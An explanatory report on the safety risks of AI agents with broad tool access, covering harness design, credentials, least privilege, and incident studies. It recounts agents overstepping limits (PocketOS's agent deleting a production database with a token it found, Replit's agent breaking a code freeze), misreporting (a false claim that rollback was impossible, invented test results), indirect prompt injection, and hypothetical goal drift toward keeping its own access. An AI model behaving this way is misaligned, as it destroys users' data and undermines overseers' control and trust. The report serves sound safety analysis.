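# Safety risks of AI agents with broad tool access: accidental damage, hijacking and goal drift

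## What a tool-using agent is and where harm can enter

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model only produces text, but the software, which engineers call the harness, can use that text to delete a file, send an email, make a payment or change a running server. The harness then adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses the next action. The ability to act makes agents useful, but it also makes their mistakes more harmful. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, while an agent's bad action may take effect before anyone knows about it.

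Harm can arise in three ways. The agent may make a mistake or overstep during ordinary work. Someone may plant text that redirects it. Or its behavior may drift from the assigned goal over a long run, and the concern about AI systems seeking power belongs to this third category.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes chatbots, which respond to a user's question, from agents, to which a user delegates a task of several steps. An agent inspects files, executes commands and uses outside tools until it finishes the task. In practice, the two overlap. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, involved at least one external tool, but so did 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT.

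### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps Codex follows, and other agents work the same way. First the harness assembles the prompt, the full text that the model will read. The prompt contains the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or operator), a list of tools and their parameters, some facts about the computer, and the user's request. The model then returns either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

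The model can reach the disk or the mail server only by writing requests to the harness, which can refuse them, ask the user first, or run the command in a sandbox, where the operating system blocks access to the network and most files. The model keeps nothing between calls, so it relies entirely on the prompt, which puts the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a file the agent just opened into one sequence of text. Labels mark where instructions come from, and Bolin lists four in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Training teaches the model to weigh text by these labels, but nothing in the software forces it to.

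Writers use the word "agent" in different ways. Bolin uses it for the harness, while *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, uses it for the model and its prompting. The wider sense, which covers both model and harness, works best for questions of safety because neither can delete a file alone.

### One task and its credentials

In a hypothetical case, Dana, the office manager at a small architecture firm, asks an agent to tidy the shared Projects folder and email the team a summary. When she set the agent up, she linked it to the firm's file storage and her mail account. Each link gave the harness a token, a string of characters that lets whoever holds it act on a system in Dana's name. Tokens, passwords and keys are all credentials.

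| Step | What happens | Credential in use | What else that credential allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness sends the system prompt, tool list and Dana's request to the model | Key to the model service | Running up charges on the firm's account |
| 2 | The model proposes listing the folder; 212 file names come back as text | Storage token | Listing every folder Dana can open, including Finance |
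| 3 | The model proposes opening files that look like duplicates; their contents come back | Storage token | Reading contracts and payroll |
| 4 | The model proposes new subfolders, 150 moves and 11 deletions; the harness executes them | Storage token | Deleting anything Dana can delete |
| 5 | The model drafts a summary and proposes sending it to six colleagues | Mail token | Reading Dana's inbox and writing to anyone as Dana |
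| 6 | The model writes "Done" and a short account of the work; the loop ends | None | Both tokens still work |

The model does not need to see any of these tokens, because the harness attaches them when it executes a call. The closing message in step 6 is text generated by the model, so it may not match what happened to the files. The storage service's log is the better record.

The last column lists much more access than the task needs. The agent needs access to only one folder to tidy it, and it can send a summary without reading an inbox. Under the rule of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task needs. Dana's agent would have a token for Projects alone that let it move files into a holding folder but not erase them, and it could send mail only to the team's addresses. But storage and mail services do not always offer such specific permissions, and Dana would have to adjust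 them for the next task, which gives her a reason to grant broad access once and leave it.

### Context, memory, sub-agents and connectors

Dana's job might fit within the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take into account at one time, but larger jobs reach that limit. Every tool result lengthens the prompt, and once the prompt passes a threshold, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing older parts with something shorter. In early versions of Codex, Bolin explains, the model wrote a summary when the user gave a command. Codex now compacts automatically and puts part of the result into an encrypted item that users cannot read.

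Compaction can drop important details. Suppose Dana had added that nobody should touch the Hadley subfolder because the firm's lawyers need it. A summary reading "sorting Projects, 140 of 212 files done" would be accurate but leave out that exception. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) warns that compaction silently erases constraints. In the system these Salesforce researchers built, every instruction and decision is stored in a file, and the agent rereads the files after each reset.

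Such files are a form of memory, which is information that stays available across steps or sessions. Chen and colleagues stress that memory and context are independent. A system with an enormous context window can still start every session with no information from earlier ones, while a system with a small window can carry out a long task by writing notes. Notes also preserve mistakes. If the agent wrongly records that Dana likes old drafts deleted, it will repeat the error next month.

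An agent can also start sub-agents, each of which gets its own context window, does part of the work and reports back. In the Salesforce system, each sub-agent receives a brief naming the task, the files to read, the constraints and what to return. It has only the information in the brief and those files. If the brief for a sub-agent sorting photographs for Dana omits the Hadley exception, the sub-agent works without that exception, although it may well use the same storage token.

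Connectors link the harness to outside services such as file storage, mail or a calendar. Many use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers only Codex's own command tool, so a service that a user connects through MCP has to enforce its own limits. Bolin also notes that such a service can change the list of tools it offers mid-conversation, so the tools a user reviewed at the start may not be the ones in use later. Connections of this kind are spreading. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of active Codex users who invoked at least one "skill" rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. A skill is a reusable set of instructions that often comes packaged with links to outside services.

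### Ability, access and authorisation

Saying that an agent "can" do something may refer to its ability, its access or its authorisation. Ability is what the model is competent to do with its tools, such as recognising duplicates or writing a command that removes ten thousand files. Access is what its credentials and sandbox let it do. Authorisation is what the user, or the user's organisation, has agreed to. Dana's agent has the ability and access to delete the Finance folder, but she never authorised it to do so.

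An agent can also have less access than its task requires. Dana may ask it to move a file that only a partner in the firm can move, and the storage service refuses. A well-behaved agent reports this and stops. Another might find a password in somebody's notes and use it, which would widen its access without changing what it is authorised to do.

Instructions can define what a model is authorised to do, but they don't change what it has access to. Codex's prompt describes the sandbox, including which folders the agent may write to, but the operating system does the blocking. Nijkamp and colleagues give a small example of the difference, in which sub-agents watching a running job sometimes ended their session before the job finished, leaving expensive computers idle. After the first occurrence, a rule against this was added to every brief, but it happened again. The harness was then given a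 guard that refuses to end such a session, and the failure did not recur. One case in one system proves little in general, but the mechanism is fairly clear. A model may overlook a sentence in a brief, but it can't get past a guard in the harness unless it finds a flaw.

Harm therefore needs both a bad action and the access to carry it out. If the model tries to delete Finance but the token covers only Projects, it gets an error message and the firm loses nothing. If the token covers everything, the firm relies on the model never to propose a bad deletion. Long runs make that reliance harder to justify. If each tool call carries an independent chance *p* of a harmful mistake, the chance of at least one in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand and 300 calls, that is about 26%. These figures are invented, and real errors tend to cluster, but a model that rarely makes a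 harmful mistake on any single call can still make one fairly often over a long job.

Cutting an agent's access to a minimum also makes it less useful, since an agent that cannot move files cannot tidy a folder. Johnston and colleagues list access to relevant files and systems among the conditions that adoption seems to depend on. An organisation that wants more from its agents will therefore face steady pressure to grant them more access.

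### Three routes to the same deleted file

Suppose that a signed contract vanishes from Dana's folder.

An agent may delete a company's data through error or overreach, with no attacker involved. In a case of error, an agent asked to delete duplicates mistakes two files with similar names for copies and deletes one it should have kept. In a case of overreach, the agent goes beyond its job. It notices that the company's storage is nearly full and empties an archive that nobody asked it to touch. Companies have lost data in both ways during routine work.

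The second route is hijacking. One of the files the agent opens in step 3 came from outside the firm, and someone has added an instruction to forward the contracts to a certain address and then delete them. This is an indirect prompt injection. The text enters the prompt as a tool result, alongside Dana's request, and models sometimes follow instructions that arrive this way. The attacker needs no password, because the agent already holds the tokens. The email won't look unusual in the mail service either, because it comes from Dana's account.

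Goal drift takes longer. If Dana leaves the agent running for weeks to keep the folder tidy, "tidy" could turn into "few files" over many compactions and notes to itself, and the agent could start to merge documents and archive live projects. Chen and colleagues call the missing property coherence, meaning that the agent's actions stay consistent with a single evolving representation of the goal, without silent drift or forgotten commitments. Researchers have measured such drift in experiments. They worry most about a version in which the agent would also come to protect what it needs to do its work, for instance by renewing its token before it expires so that nobody can interrupt the tidying.

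These three routes to harm can overlap. A drifting agent usually ends up overreaching, and a planted instruction can stay in the agent's memory and affect its behaviour gradually. The right remedy still depends on the cause. Better judgement in the model does little against a skilled attacker if the model cannot tell whose instructions it is reading. An access token with narrow permissions helps in all three cases, because the storage service refuses the deletion whatever led to it.

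### How long agents work alone in late 2026

The best-known measure of the difficulty of tasks agents can complete is the 50% time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the hours a human expert would need, at which an agent has an even chance of success. It does not directly measure how long an agent runs unattended, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main result, which is that recent models, including OpenAI's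 GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Models do less well on work that calls for judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

People also still intervene often. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that, over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in OpenAI's research organisation that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, from a later OpenAI release, that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

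In a much longer run, Nijkamp and colleagues had an agent spend ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result while a person checked in once a day. The main agent went through 47 context resets, handed work to sub-agents in 438 sessions and referred 25 questions to the person. The team fairly describes the run as an existence proof from a single deployment.

For most users, the number of agents may matter more than the length of any one run. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. In OpenAI's research organisation, by mid-August, agents did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for each workday of human labour. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the top 1% of the company's internal users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. Nobody can watch that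 much work in a day, so most of those tool calls ran unwatched.

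## How routine tasks end in destroyed data

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. No attacker was involved, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day, before he knew whether he would get the data back.

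### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them. PocketOS rented its servers and storage from Railway, a hosting company. The agent hit a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that a key or password did not fit the system it was meant for. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway, when it could have stopped and reported the mismatch.

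To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation on the account, including deletions. The agent used the token in a single call to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands to the service. Railway's software carried out the call immediately, without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. It erased the production database, which held the live records that customers depended on, along with the backups.

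The deletion probably happened on 24 April. Crane's post, from Saturday the 25th, places it on the previous afternoon, and both the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* give the 24th. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, describes Sunday the 26th as the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on the 25th, but that is probably the date of the post.

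On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. It recovered the remaining data on Sunday, and Leib quotes Crane as saying that this happened within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepping in. By then the rental firms had spent the weekend doing emergency manual work.

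Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's reply in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms Crane's account of the token and the single call but disagrees with him on two points. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab replies that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace, one project, or a single environment within a project, such as staging. The PocketOS token covered the whole account, and he concedes that Railway's own process for creating tokens made the broadest choice the easiest. These scopes limit where a token works, but Crane had also complained that nothing limited what a token could do there. None of the stored tokens Abdelwahab lists would allow domain changes but block deletions.

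Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, wrote that they were stored in the same volume as the data. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and the agent's call had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. He adds that a person deleting the volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, while the older API route the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions now wait 48 hours too.

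The recovery that PocketOS got might not work for other deletions. In a thread on Railway's help forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data inside a database asked for the same help. A reply called the two scenarios very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume itself, and Railway keeps a snapshot of deleted volumes.

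Crane says that both Cursor's system prompt and his own project rules told the agent to be careful. But the rule that the agent later quoted in full forbids destructive "git" commands, which act on the history of a program's code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume through a web call is a different operation, so the agent violated the purpose of that rule more than its wording. The agent also quoted a rule against guessing, which applies more directly to what it did.

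### Replit, DataTalks.Club and a Swedish television series

In a well-known case before the PocketOS deletion, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application in July 2025 with the agent of Replit, a company whose service both writes and hosts programs. He reported on X that he had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It later wrote that it had seen empty query results and panicked. It also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he tried and the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate the databases for development and live use.

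People made more of the decisions in the DataTalks.Club case. Alexey Grigorev, who runs this community and its free courses for data engineers, described the loss of 26 February 2026 the following month in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and records everything it manages in a state file. He had just moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. When his agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, ran Terraform to set up a second website, Terraform had no record of the existing servers and began to create them all again.

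Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he also told it not to touch production and to show him a list first. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across. Without his noticing, the agent unpacked it into the working folder, so Terraform's record now listed the real course platform. The agent then proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command, which removes everything in the record, instead of deleting duplicates one at a time. Grigorev thought this sensible and let it run. The command destroyed the database, the network around it and two and a half years of students' homework, projects and rankings.

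The automatic backups were lost as well, because Amazon's cloud service, AWS, deletes them along with the database. AWS support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. To get help that quickly, he had to buy a support plan that adds about 10% to his bill. The small setup mistake on the new laptop, which Fortune (2026) blamed for the loss, only partly explains it. The mistake produced the duplicates, but the destroy command would have removed little else if the old state file had stayed on the old laptop.

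In the Swedish case, an AI agent probably did not delete the data. In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to a server and that the agent had erased the finished season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* ("TV4 postpones premiere") (Örn, 2026) repeated the claim on 14 October and included the first response from the broadcaster, TV4, which confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI involvement. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) presented the AI claim as fact, although its subtitle gave TV4's newer explanation of human error and a failed backup. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that by 19 October TV4 had investigated and found that AI played no part. TV4 has a reputation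 to protect, but only anonymous sources support the claim that AI was responsible.

| Case | Access held | Instruction in force | Mistaken belief | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The live database | Change nothing without permission | That the database was empty, by the agent's own later account | The records, by a rollback the agent had called impossible |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | All the cloud infrastructure, with permission prompts off | Delete only the duplicates and leave production alone | That Terraform's record listed only the duplicates; Grigorev shared this belief | Everything, after 24 hours, from a copy held by AWS |
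| PocketOS, April 2026 | The whole hosting account, through a token the agent found | Do not guess; no destructive git commands unless asked | That the deletion would affect only staging, by the agent's own later account | Everything, after about two days, from Railway's backups |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | No agent involved, according to TV4 | Not reported | Not reported | The raw footage; editors must recut the season, and the premiere moves to 2027 |

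### The steps that recur

In the three agent cases, the commands worked as designed, but the agent misjudged what they would affect. Neither Grigorev nor his agent took the seconds needed to check the state file before the destroy command ran, and the PocketOS agent apparently never made the equally quick check of which environment the volume belonged to.

In each case, the agent met an obstacle shortly before it did the damage. The PocketOS agent had a credential mismatch, Grigorev's agent had a tedious cleanup, and Replit's agent, if its own account is right, had queries that unexpectedly returned nothing. The first two agents then switched to a more powerful tool than the one they had been using. The PocketOS agent went from a test login to a token for the whole account, and Grigorev's went from deleting single items to deleting everything on record. Abdelwahab writes that a person who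 notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. His employer has an interest in that reading, but these two cases fit it.

The agents had wider access than their tasks required, for ordinary reasons. Railway's process favoured the broad token. Grigorev put his new website in the same Terraform project as the course platform, against his agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

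Railway's API did not require confirmation, and Grigorev had turned off Claude Code's usual permission prompts. A prompt might not have helped him, however, because he saw the destroy command and agreed with it, sharing the agent's mistaken idea of what it would delete. A confirmation prompt needs to show what the command will affect, in this case by naming the live database.

Crane and Grigorev both believed they had backups, but in each case the call that deleted the data also deleted every recent copy the customer could reach. Both were saved by a copy that only the provider controlled and that neither had known existed. TV4's incident also ended with a failed backup, though no agent was involved. Companies lost data this way long before agents existed, but an agent can go from hitting an obstacle to deleting data before a person has read the error message.

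### What 290 reports show about the damage

Three famous cases cannot show what usually happens. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent act without asking.) The paper collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing the files on a user's own computer. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The collection excludes duplicates and cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action.

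They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated working attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. The damage figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits. The authors first labelled 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the authors compared its labels with their own on the first 100 and reviewed its output by hand.

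Overwriting was the most common kind of damage, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaks of secrets such as passwords and keys at 17%. Overwriting is harder to notice than deletion because a file with the right name is still there. Agents replaced working code with placeholders, or real content with generated data. In 42% of the cases, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). One agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde (~), but the command line reads an unquoted tilde as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted the home directory instead.

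Where an incident report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were permanent (23% fully and 17% partly). Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to undo. Among users whose awareness could be established, 83% noticed the harm at once. About 8% never noticed, typically because the harm was a silent theft of credentials that a security researcher later described.

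None of these figures is a rate per task. People who lose a thesis are more likely to post about it than people who can undo the damage, so the 40% may well be too high for mishaps in general. Users may never report silent overwriting, however. Nearly a quarter of the 207 cases are demonstrated attacks, which may have caused no actual loss. Broader AI incident registries also depend on what people choose to report. Zhong and colleagues looked only at files on users' own machines, so their study excludes hosted databases like that of PocketOS. The figures do support the conclusion that, among reported cases, damage beyond the project folder is common and users often cannot reverse it.

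### What an agent's confession is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It replied with a list of the rules it had broken, beginning with the one against guessing, and wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as the agent "on the record", and the confession made the story famous. Although it reads like testimony, the agent did not produce it the way a witness would.

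The model's only record of the deletion was the transcript in its prompt, which ended with Crane's demand for an explanation, and it generated text that fitted. A different model given the same transcript could have written much the same apology. Researchers have repeatedly found that models' explanations of their own output can misrepresent what produced it. Models also tend to produce answers that please the user, as Live Science mentions, and Crane, who had just lost his database, was likely to find an admission of guilt more acceptable than a defence.

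Parts of such a statement are still useful because they can be checked. The agent wrote that Crane had never asked for a deletion, and the transcript would show whether that is true. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Nobody can confirm that from a log, and an agent that made the call without representing the environment at all could have written the same sentence afterwards. In the table above, the "mistaken belief" entries for PocketOS and Replit rely on such claims, so they are weaker than the entry for DataTalks.Club, where the swapped state file explains what happened.

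Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, and he would have given up his data if he had believed it. Agents often don't acknowledge the damage at all. Among the cases in which Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, apologised in 21%, and made false claims in 11%, for example by inventing test results or recovery steps. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, but the reports can't show that the model intended to deceive.

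*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates another weakness of explaining an agent's actions by its motives. When an agent oversteps its authority, one can say that it cared more about finishing the task, but if it had stopped, one could have said that it understood the limit and respected it. Either explanation sounds plausible after the event, so neither explains much.

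Experiments give better evidence of why an agent destroyed data. *Why did my model do that*, a LessWrong post, changes one feature of a scenario after another to see which ones alter a model's misbehaviour, partly because critics kept objecting that the model was merely confused. An investigator could study the PocketOS deletion the same way, by replaying the task many times on a copy of the system. If the deletions stopped once the volume's name contained the word "production", that would be real evidence that the agent was mistaken about what it was deleting.

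Developers can also train a model to report on itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method in which the model produces a separate, structured account of whether it followed its instructions. According to researchers quoted by Willison (2026), training rewards this account only for honesty, so the model can admit misconduct without losing the reward for its original answer. Such training may make the reports more accurate. The apology Crane received was an ordinary reply to a user, not a report of this kind.

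### Did the model fail, or the permissions?

The people closest to these cases evidently disagree about what kind of failure occurred. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and put off discussing the model's role. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions. Grigorev wrote that the loss in his case was his own fault.

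There is a good argument that the model failed. Nobody at PocketOS authorised a deletion or gave the agent that token for its task, and a human contractor who did the same could not easily excuse it by blaming weak access controls. Abdelwahab points out that Railway's API had always carried out authenticated requests at once, and that automated scripts relied on this. A script with the wrong credential would normally have stopped with an error, but the agent could choose its own next step and looked for another credential.

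Those who blame the permissions can accept all of this and still argue that the model's bad decision would have done no harm if the token had covered only staging. Crane anticipated the reply that he should have used a better model. He was already using what he considered the best one on the market, with explicit safety rules. He concludes that a system prompt is only advice and that the systems the agent connects to have to enforce the rules. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev says he does not blame Claude for running a command that he saw and did not stop. He mainly blames his own way of working, which let the agent reach production.

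Zhong and colleagues found the model to be a cause in 168 of the 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. These counts do not settle which is most at fault. The harness leads partly because almost any harmful action also counts as a failure of some guardrail to stop it. The researchers have also built a file system that takes control away from the model, and their framework naturally favours that remedy. The overlap is more informative than the ranking. The counts add up to 491, or about 1.7 causes per report, so a search for one party at fault will often miss other causes.

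The reports give reasons to doubt that either more capable models or tighter permissions would be enough alone. A more capable model would presumably choose fewer wrong actions, which figure in 130 reports. But in 28 reports, compaction had removed the user's instruction from the context window, and no model can follow an instruction it no longer receives. The same thing happened in a widely reported deletion of an email inbox. Permissions fail if they cover only certain commands. In 77 reports, the harness had restricted its built-in file tools, but the agent could still reach the same files through the command line. Grigorev repeats a story from X about an agent that could not use the usual delete command and wrote a short program that did the same thing. A limit works better when it applies to the data itself, whichever command the agent uses.

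Users who stopped reading the prompts also seem to deserve little of the blame. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking; otherwise, they could have had to answer hundreds of requests in one session. In another 31, the prompts did not tell the user what the command would do.

The model's behaviour explains why the agent tried to delete the PocketOS database, and the permissions explain why the attempt succeeded and why the backups were deleted too. The model played a large part in the PocketOS loss, since it went beyond its task and used a credential that nobody had given it. Its part was smaller at DataTalks.Club, where the agent had warned against the shared setup but then handled the state file carelessly, and a person who knew Terraform well let the last command run.

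On the whole, the permission design deserves more of the blame than the model, because people could have found and fixed the problem beforehand. Anyone could have looked up what the PocketOS token allowed, but nobody could have known from examining the model that it would search for one. The operator, PocketOS, and the provider, Railway, share that responsibility. PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file, and Railway had issued it without a clear warning and kept an old API route that lacked the dashboard's delay. But Railway was better placed to act, because one change to its API gave all its customers 48 hours to undo such a deletion. Otherwise, each customer would have had to find and replace its own tokens.

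## What the incident counts show

The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered cover only files on users' own computers. Three other collections are broader. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 199 incidents for ROGUE-AI, the team's system for re-enacting reported incidents and testing their causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) has 487 records. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) counts 698 "scheming-related" incidents for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank. The three collections count different things, so the largest total does not indicate the most harm.

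| | ROGUE-AI | Agent Incident Registry | CLTR study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Web searches, followed by a check of the most detailed account available | 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures and the press | Posts on X with an image or a link to a shared chat |
| Period | First reported January 2025 to October 2026 | Disclosed from 2022 to 5 September 2026 | Posted 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 |
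| Inclusion rule | An action that the agent chose, and took through a tool, caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal | An event or vulnerability involving an agent-specific mechanism, with a source and an exact quotation | Clear evidence of an AI system acting against its user's or developer's intentions, or hiding something |
| Coding | Two AI models, with a third to settle disagreements | One person, with a second reviewing every label | One AI model, after a cheaper model's first screening |
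| Total | 199 | 487 | 698 |

News coverage alone would have been a poor basis for any of these counts. Wang and colleagues started with 253 reports and corrected 76, usually because a number, a date or a model's name was wrong. Two more reports, including the one on the Swedish television deletion, conflicted with their own sources.

The AI models used to label incidents seem fairly reliable, at least on simple questions. One of the ROGUE-AI team read 30 incidents at random and agreed with the models on the attacker and the root cause in all 30. A model then relabelled 72 incidents without seeing the first labels. It matched them on whether there was an attacker in 66 incidents and on the root cause in 55, so the figures for causes are less reliable than those for attackers. Kumar and colleagues used human reviewers, but the second could see the first's labels, so nobody knows how often two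 people working separately would have agreed.

### Realised and demonstrated harm

Kumar and colleagues open with two cases from 2025. In the Replit deletion, a real customer lost data. In the other case, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the email. The registry counts harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence. It records the email attack as demonstrated because no customer harm was documented, although the paper describing the attack calls it a "real-world exploit".

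The Copilot demonstration showed what an attacker could do, while the Replit deletion caused a user an actual loss. A total that counts both will rise whenever security researchers publish more, even if no user loses anything that year.

In the registry, whether a record involves realised harm depends almost entirely on how the case became public. Real parties suffered harm in 92 of 110 attacks or attempts seen in the wild and 87 of 92 failures without an attacker, compared with only 2 of 199 vulnerabilities disclosed to vendors and 3 of 86 research demonstrations. Overall, 184 of the 487 records (38%) involve realised harm, but this mostly reflects how many cases of each kind the team found. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 81 (24%) involve realised harm. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336, none with realised harm. Excluding them raises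 the share to 31%.

Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but the same problem keeps these records from showing it. Among those 336 records, the share with realised harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents. This gap is misleading because 76 of the 83 assistant records are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% and 45%.

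The 199 incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue are similarly divided. Real parties suffered harm in 72 of them. In another 89, researchers demonstrated an attack on a product already on sale. A further 28 come from vendors' own evaluations, and the remaining 10 are attack campaigns described in threat reports. The causes of real harm differ sharply from those in the catalogue as a whole.

| Main causes in ROGUE-AI | What the agent did | All 199 | The 72 with harm in the wild |
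|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | Followed text planted in a web page, email or file | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | Did roughly what the user asked, but took a high-impact step that would normally need confirmation or a limit | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Left the scope of its task in pursuit of the goal | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
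| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule, such as a code freeze | 8 | 7 |

Another 21 incidents involve tools or software packages that were malicious or were altered after the user approved them. Data loss was the most common harm in the 72 real-world cases, occurring in 32 of them, followed by data disclosure and containment breaches, with 10 each. Sixty-two of the real-world cases had no attacker, compared with one of the 89 demonstrations.

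The incident counts may understate the risk of hijacking, partly because it can be harder to notice than accidental damage. A deleted database is obvious by the next morning, but an agent that copies a mailbox to a stranger leaves everything in place, so the victim may never find out. Researchers also report many weaknesses to vendors before criminals use them. Still, most of the *known* harm so far came from agents doing ordinary work badly, and a defence that looks only for planted instructions would have missed it.

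### What "scheming-related" covers

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. They found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, told to keep anything borderline, narrowed these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post, including any screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more. The team merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

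To test the scoring, two people rated 52 posts. Opus agreed with their joint verdict slightly more than they had agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But 52 posts are too few to rule out a small error rate, and even if Opus wrongly flagged only one harmless post in 500, more than 360 of the 895 would be false alarms.

The team defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the system's developers or users intend. A "scheming-related" incident needs only either concealment or misalignment, and a single action against the user's intentions is enough. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the score for clear but partial evidence, fairly minor behaviour, or a report of doubtful credibility. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9.

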